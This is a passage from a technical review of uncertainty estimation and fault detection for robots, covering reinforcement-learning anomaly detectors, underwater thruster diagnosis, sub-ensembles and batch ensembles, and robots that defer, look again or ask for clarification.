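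Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compare eight detectors more directly in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They trained one policy to land a simulated spacecraft and introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through each run. Two of the detectors use ensembles of networks that predict the next state. One measures how much the networks disagree, and its AUROC averaged 0.720. The other, called PEDM, measures how far the predictions are from what happened, and its AUROC averaged 0.874. If an engine loses half its thrust, the networks may all agree on the wrong position for the craft, so disagreement stays low while the prediction error rises.

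This does not refute the 2021 result, because the networks in that study predicted values and actions, not the next state. But it suggests that a robot should check its predictions against the outcome whenever it can. The spread has the advantage of being available before the robot acts, and researchers still use it. For example, *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) detects unfamiliar conditions from the variance of an ensemble's value predictions, but notes that variance alone cannot distinguish noise from a real change.

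### Building a fair test

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, criticize benchmarks, including the 2021 one, for simulating disturbances that have no pattern over time, such as fresh random noise at every step or a constant change in gravity. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, produces similar errors in successive images. To imitate this, the researchers trained policies with random noise and then, partway through a run, made each noise value depend on earlier ones without making the noise stronger.

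PEDM, then the leading detector, almost failed this test on Cartpole, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.62 when the observations contained noise. The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings and reached 0.81 to 0.93. On older Cartpole tests with severe faults, PEDM did better, scoring 0.90 or more while DEXTER scored 0.71 or less. The researchers did not test the detectors from 2021, so their results show a gap in that benchmark but leave open how ensembles of policies would do. A spread calculated from one observation at a time seems unlikely to reveal a pattern that exists only across several.

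Nasvytis and colleagues also change how a detector decides to raise an alarm. They add up the scores over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + A(t) − Ā)

where A(t) is the current anomaly score and Ā its average in normal operation. Suppose the normal average is 0.5 and a slight fault raises the score to 0.6. No single score stands out, but the sum grows by 0.1 at each step and reaches 1 after ten. With this rule, DEXTER noticed patterned noise in the Cartpole observations after 13 to 23 steps on average. A later detector, which Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) describe in *DEEDEE*, replaces the hundreds of statistics with two: the average of the recent readings and how similar the latest one is to the others. It needs about 600 times less computation and was about five percentage points more accurate on average than strong alternatives.

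Mittag and colleagues found another way that a test can give misleading results. Some scores drift upwards during every run, even when nothing is wrong, so a detector can appear to detect a late fault when its score is high only because the run is nearly over. On fault-free runs, one detector separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812. When they compared faulty steps only with normal steps from the same point in a run, its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.539, little better than guessing. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro do not describe controlling for this. Such a control could matter for Cartpole, where a run ends when the pole falls, so runs in which the policy fails are shorter than normal ones.

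A good AUROC does not ensure a timely alarm either. PEDM was the best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones, but its alarm threshold was the highest score seen in normal operation. It took an average of 272 of the 334 remaining steps to raise an alarm, while the detector based on disagreement took an average of 132.

### Unfamiliar scenes that the robot can handle

The 2021 benchmark left out altered versions that the policy could handle, but newer robots encounter many such cases. Developers now train robot policies on large collections of human demonstrations. These policies often succeed with objects and backgrounds that were not in the demonstrations, so an alarm at every new object would interrupt them needlessly.

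Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore designed their system, FIPER, to raise an alarm only when observations have been unfamiliar for some time and the policy is also unsure what to do. To measure the policy's uncertainty, they have it generate many possible actions for the same observation and calculate their entropy. They use entropy rather than variance because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right will produce two very different groups of actions, although either would work. With the standard deviation that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used, such a choice could look like uncertainty. FIPER needs no examples of failure, since a few successful runs are enough to set both thresholds.

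Ensembles remain useful for these policies. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, study policies that turn random numbers into an action in small steps. They trained two copies and measured how much the copies disagreed about the direction of each step. In simulation and on a real robot arm, this disagreement detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 72%, eight percentage points above the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not.

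The gain came largely from fewer false alarms. The disagreement method raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, while two detectors that looked only for unfamiliar observations raised none in 58% and 54%. If the 72% and the 81% cover the same runs, the method missed about 37% of the failures, and a robot relying on it alone would carry on through them.

### Finding a fault in a thruster

Engineers cannot tell from any of these alarms what to repair. In the spacecraft benchmark, the best detector for a stuck engine control checked how common the craft's current state was in normal runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.919. Mittag and colleagues point out that it detected the consequences of the fault without identifying the cause.

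In *Modeling and Soft-fault Diagnosis of Underwater Thrusters with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Nascimento and Valdenegro-Toro (2018) tried to identify the cause of a failure. They studied underwater vehicles that inspect structures such as wind farms and oil rigs for long periods, where operators can rarely reach them. A soft fault is a gradual loss of performance, for example as marine organisms grow on a propeller, while a hard fault is sudden, such as a blade breaking.

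Their method first learns how a healthy thruster behaves. The model, a type of recurrent network called NARX, predicts the motor's rotational speed and current from recent measurements and inputs:

y(t) = f(y(t−1), …, y(t−n), u(t−1), …, u(t−q)) + ε

Here y is the speed and current, u is the control signal and supply voltage, and ε is the remaining error. Past values matter because the thruster takes about 0.6 seconds to respond to a command. The fault signal is the residual, which is the measurement minus the prediction. If the model predicts a current of 5 amperes and the motor draws 4, the residual is −1.

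A second network then classifies the residuals into one of six conditions. Three are healthy states at supply voltages of 15, 13 and 11.8 volts. The other three are one broken blade, two broken blades, and a propeller coated with silicone to imitate marine growth. Under the paper's definition, the broken blades are hard faults, so only the silicone coating represents a soft fault.

The best classifier was a plain network without memory, which was right 78% of the time with residuals and 74% with the raw measurements. An LSTM, a recurrent network with built-in memory, reached 72% and 69% respectively. Residuals helped both, probably because they contain information about how a healthy thruster should behave.

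The results for each condition are less encouraging than the overall figure of 78%. The classifier recognised both lower voltages every time and one broken blade 94% of the time. But it labelled 77% of the samples from a healthy thruster at 15 volts as a broken blade, so a vehicle that acted on its output would often return for repairs it did not need. It recognised two broken blades only 14% of the time, mostly reporting one instead, and it mistook 31% of the silicone samples for normal operation. The six success rates average only 66%, so the overall figure probably reflects a test set with more samples from the easy conditions.

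The classifier can also only output one of its six conditions. If a rope caught in the propeller, it would still report a voltage, a broken blade or marine growth. Valdenegro-Toro later criticised the same weakness in computer vision. The residual is more general, because a large one indicates that something has changed even if the fault has no label. Nascimento and Valdenegro-Toro did not test the residual on its own as an alarm.

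Such an alarm would need to account for how reliable the model of the healthy thruster is. They trained the model on a control signal that rose and fell once every 100 seconds, and it explained 97% of the variation in new data of the same kind. When the signal changed four times as fast, the figure fell to 64%, which they attribute partly to outliers. A healthy thruster could therefore produce large residuals when its control signal changes quickly, and the model provides no uncertainty estimate to distinguish a poor prediction from a fault.

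*Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes water tank experiments in which a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range with each prediction, puts confidence intervals around the residuals of the vehicle's motion. The system calculates a separate test score for each horizontal thruster and estimates how severe the fault is. Faults in different horizontal thrusters are hard to tell apart because the thrusters push the vehicle in similar ways.

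## Making uncertainty estimates usable on working robots

In the 2021 paper, Valdenegro-Toro calls the amount of computation required the "biggest barrier" to using uncertainty methods in computer vision. MC Dropout and deep ensembles both multiply the computation, by a factor of about 20 for the ensemble that did best on indoor laser scans.

### Sharing the early layers

Two years earlier, Valdenegro-Toro (2019), in *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, had proposed a cheaper ensemble, with partial funding from a project on autonomous harbour cleaning. The method divides a network into a trunk T, the early layers that extract features from the image, and a head K, the last layers, which turn those features into class probabilities. It has four steps:

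1. Train T and K together as an ordinary network.
2. Freeze the weights of T.
3. Attach a new head with random starting weights and train only that head, on the full training set. Repeat until there are n heads.
4. For a new image, run T once, pass its output to every head and average the results.

In symbols, the prediction is:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ Kᵢ(T(x))

A full ensemble of n networks requires n × (T + K) units of computation, where T is the computation for the trunk and K is the computation for one head. A sub-ensemble requires T + n × K. If the trunk takes 90 units and each head takes 10, five full networks take 500 units and a sub-ensemble with five heads takes 140, a 3.6-fold reduction. If the trunk and each head take 50 units, the sub-ensemble takes 300 and the reduction shrinks to 1.7-fold. The reduction therefore depends on where engineers split the network.

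On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, sub-ensembles needed 1.5 to 2.5 times fewer operations than full ensembles, but their error rate was about two percentage points higher. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the paper reports 5 to 15 times fewer operations. The largest reductions came from copying only the final classification layers, which gave probabilities hardly better than those of a single network. Versions that copied more layers came close to the full ensemble's quality with two to five times fewer operations.

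Valdenegro-Toro also tested whether networks trained on house numbers would recognise the CIFAR10 photographs as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for entropy.

| Members | Sub-ensemble | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.787 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.994 |
| 15 | 0.973 | 0.996 |

Five heads recover most of the full ensemble's ability to detect unfamiliar images, although even 15 heads do not match five full networks. In the first row, where each method has one member, both are the same kind of network, one trunk with one head, yet they score 0.655 and 0.787. This difference probably comes from chance variation between training runs, and it is more than four times the gap at five members, so measuring how much sharing a trunk hurts detection would require several repetitions.

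Sharing also makes the result depend on one trunk. Over ten training runs, Valdenegro-Toro found a strong correlation between the error of the first network and the error of the sub-ensemble built on it. The heads receive only the features the trunk extracts, so if the trunk discards the detail that makes an object unusual, no head can respond to it.

All these savings are in the number of operations. Valdenegro-Toro left timing on real processors to future work, and the experiments used standard image datasets rather than a harbour robot.

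### Later tests and measured times

Achrack, Kellerman and Barzilay (2020), in *Multi-Loss Sub-Ensembles for Accurate Classification with Uncertainty Estimation*, tested sub-ensembles against their own variant and found that performance varied greatly between datasets. Sub-ensembles and full ensembles were about equally accurate on the large ImageNet dataset, at 80.2% and 80.1%, but on CIFAR100 the sub-ensemble reached only 60.9%, compared with 70.9%.

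Their result on house numbers is stranger. The sub-ensemble was right 96.2% of the time, but its calibration error was 0.652, so its average confidence must have been only about 0.31. Its entropy was close to the maximum for both right and wrong answers, so a robot that stopped whenever entropy was high would have stopped at almost every image. Valdenegro-Toro had found good calibration on the same dataset, so the training procedure may be the cause. Another weakness of the comparison is that the "full ensembles" appear to be versions saved at the end of one training run, not independently trained networks.

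Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing timings in *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification*. Their networks labelled every pixel of a street scene, and the ensembles had ten members. A single network took 18 milliseconds per image, the sub-ensemble 132 and the full ensemble 668, or about 56, 7.6 and 1.5 images a second. The sub-ensemble was five times as fast as the full ensemble but took more than seven times as long as a single network. The full ensemble took 37 times as long as a single network, although it needs only about ten times the operations, so operation counts cannot replace timing.

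On familiar scenes, the sub-ensemble's uncertainty estimates were as useful for flagging errors as the full ensemble's, and it needs less computation. Landgraf and colleagues marked a pixel as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the image's average. This caught 46% of the wrongly labelled pixels with the sub-ensemble, 42% with the full ensemble and 40% with the single network. They prefer full ensembles for unfamiliar scenes.

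### Other ways to cut the cost

A single network can also learn to estimate its own error. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, added five uncertainty methods, including sub-ensembles, to Depth Anything V2, a large pre-trained model that estimates distances from one photograph. They found the most promising method to be a network that outputs a distance μ and a variance s², trained to minimise:

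L = ½ × [(y − μ)²/s² + log s²]

where y is the true distance. Suppose the prediction is wrong by 2 metres. If the network gives a standard deviation s of 1 metre, the loss is 2.0. It falls to 1.19 for 2 metres and rises again to 1.51 for 4 metres, so training rewards an honest estimate of the error. The method runs as fast as the original model. However, it learns from errors on the training data and so estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and relying on that alone is one of the three mistakes in Valdenegro-Toro's 2021 paper.

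Batch ensembles keep several different networks but store them compactly. All members share one set of weights W, and member i multiplies it by its own pattern:

Wᵢ = W ∘ rᵢ sᵢᵀ

The form resembles Flipout's random signs, but here each member has its own lists rᵢ and sᵢ, learned during training. In a layer with 100 inputs and 50 units, W has 5,000 entries and each member adds only 150. Unlike the heads of a sub-ensemble, the members can differ in the early layers too.

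Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, trained an eight-member batch ensemble on computer-generated images of five industrial parts. It took about 1.5 times as long to run as a single network, compared with eight times for a full ensemble, and was just as accurate. When they showed it ten unfamiliar parts, its uncertainty rose about as much as the full ensemble's. They did not test sub-ensembles. Their network was tiny, with about 81,000 weights, and took greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, so it is uncertain whether the method would work as well in a robot's much larger vision network.

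### What a warning can achieve

An uncertainty estimate makes a robot safer only if it leads to a better action. The 2021 paper cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a collision in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which a car with an experimental automated driving system hit a pedestrian. Valdenegro-Toro writes that a car would ideally hand control to a human when its perception became too uncertain.

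Better uncertainty estimates alone could not guarantee a different outcome in such a case. The warning has to come early enough, and the car must either brake safely or have a driver who is ready to take over. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels 50 metres in three seconds, so a driver who needs that long to understand the situation may take over too late. Frequent false alarms would make this worse. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) that robots that defer too readily can overwhelm their human operators and cause delays.

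The simplest design lets a robot act when its uncertainty is below a threshold and defer to a fallback otherwise. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle tested this rule in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) on three datasets for recognising human activities. They compared seven uncertainty scores, including MC Dropout, an ensemble of three networks and simple scores from a single network. When all the methods deferred equally often, the methods mostly deferred on the same inputs. On a set of first-person videos, for example, each method's decisions matched those based on ordinary entropy at least 97.8% of the time.

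The threshold had a much larger effect. On the same videos, the network was wrong 36.5% of the time overall, but only 19.9% of the time on the tenth of inputs where it was most confident. Gaus and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that minimises the expected cost:

J = C(error) × R × A + C(defer) × (1 − A)

Here A is the share of inputs on which the robot acts, R is the error rate among them, and the two C values are the costs of a mistake and of a deferral. With R at 19.9%, acting on even the most confident tenth of inputs is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than about five times as much as a deferral. A collision usually costs far more than a pause, so a robot that risks collisions would need a more accurate network before any threshold could make it useful. Gaus and colleagues also found that uncertainty did not rank errors reliably until the network's accuracy reached a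 level between 33% and 70%, depending on the dataset.

They then ran a simulated robot through a narrow passage. As they let it act more often, its collision rate rose from 7% to 35%. Collisions also increased substantially when the robot's fallback was to drive straight on rather than wait. The simulation is crude, because it turns activity labels into "left", "straight" or "right" by an arbitrary numerical rule, and they did not test a physical robot.

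When the researchers left a fifth of the activity classes out of training, entropy separated them from the known classes no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.35, 0.42 and 0.49 on the three datasets. On the first-person videos, the network assigned higher confidence on average to unseen activities than to known ones, probably because the two looked similar. These figures come from an ordinary network's probabilities, so the finding that the methods are interchangeable applies to mistakes on familiar activities and does not contradict the advantage of ensembles on unfamiliar images.

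### Robots that look again or ask

Trials on physical robots give more direct evidence that uncertainty can improve behaviour. In *MaskVal*, Quentin and Goehring (2024) used an industrial arm that picked car antennas and handles from a conveyor belt and placed them in a container. One network outlines each part in the camera image, and another estimates its position and orientation. MaskVal draws the part's 3D model at that position and orientation and measures how well the drawing overlaps the outline, using intersection over union. The uncertainty is one minus this overlap.

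For antennas, the arm grasped the part if the uncertainty was at most 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, it moved the camera to a better position and took another picture, and above 0.6 it continued its search. Quentin and Goehring compared this method with using no uncertainty estimate and with using an ensemble of two position networks. Each uncertainty method handled 40 parts of each type, and the version without uncertainty handled fewer. In the table, precision is the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and recall is lower when more parts remain on the belt after the time limit.

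| Part | Measure | No uncertainty | Ensemble | MaskVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna | Precision | 90.0 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Antenna | Recall | 82.5 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Handle | Precision | 61.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Handle | Recall | 50.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

With MaskVal, the arm was more cautious but placed more parts, because without an uncertainty estimate it wasted time reaching into empty space. The ensemble was too cautious on antennas, where its recall was low because it rejected too many good estimates. However, it had only two networks, while Valdenegro-Toro's experiments generally used at least five.

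MaskVal adds little computation because the position network already needs the outline. But if the outline is wrong, the position estimated from it may be wrong in a matching way, and the two will agree even though both are wrong. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a general problem in robots made of connected components. If three components each have a 10% chance of error, all three will be wrong once in a thousand cases when their errors are independent, but once in ten when they all rely on the same mistaken identification.

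The paper also argues that a single confidence score can hide whether the robot is unsure what an instruction means or whether an action worked. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a robot that can choose between several responses to uncertainty. It receives instructions such as "pick all medical objects", and a vision-language model identifies the objects. The robot can grasp an object, remove an obstacle, ask an open question or ask a person to confirm a particular object.

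The system estimates uncertainty by searching a labelled collection for similar images and instructions and checking how often the model was right on them, rather than using the model's own stated confidence. Mixed results indicate aleatoric uncertainty, and a lack of similar examples indicates epistemic uncertainty. In a simplified version that starts from even odds, 9 correct answers in 10 similar cases give an estimated reliability of 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 90 correct answers in 100 cases, the estimate rises to 0.90 and the standard deviation falls to 0.03.

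Zhang and colleagues tested five systems on a mobile robot with an arm, using ten scenes of seven objects each. The three systems with uncertainty estimates had 2, 10 and 11 failures in 70 trials each. Two systems in which GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, made the decisions without these estimates had 29 and 31. Nearly all of their failures came from choosing the wrong object. These two systems could also ask questions, so the advantage of the other three came from asking at the right times. The improvement is large, but the significance test treats the 70 trials as independent even though seven objects shared each scene. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the person answering the robot's questions was reliable.

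The system used three data-centre graphics processors and took 5 to 10 seconds to process the scene after each grasp, mostly because of the vision-language model. That may be acceptable for sorting objects on a table but would be far too slow for driving.

### What counts as unfamiliar

In the tests of deep sub-ensembles, it was clear which inputs were unfamiliar, because the network was trained on house numbers and then given photographs of animals and vehicles. Newer robots often use models trained on vast internet data that developers can rarely inspect. Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for something to be out-of-distribution "for the internet". A robot's model may have been trained on thousands of pictures of a pressure cooker and still be unable to open one safely. They also consider ordinary ensembles computationally infeasible for models of this size, so the problem Valdenegro-Toro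 worked on, reducing the computation ensembles need, has become harder.

They recommend lightweight methods such as conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that the robot's list of possible answers includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee applies only when new cases resemble the labelled examples. If several objects remain on the list, the robot can ask which one the user means. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on recorded images with simulated answers, and it found the right objects more often than the alternatives did for any given number of questions.

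Their robot judges how unfamiliar a new case is by comparing it with the labelled collection, so it does not need the model's training data. When the researchers added noise to images or instructions, the epistemic estimate rose, as it should. But the collection has to represent the robot's surroundings. The robot may ask unnecessary questions if the collection lacks an object that the model knows well, and it may be too confident about a difficult example of an object if the collection contains only easy ones.
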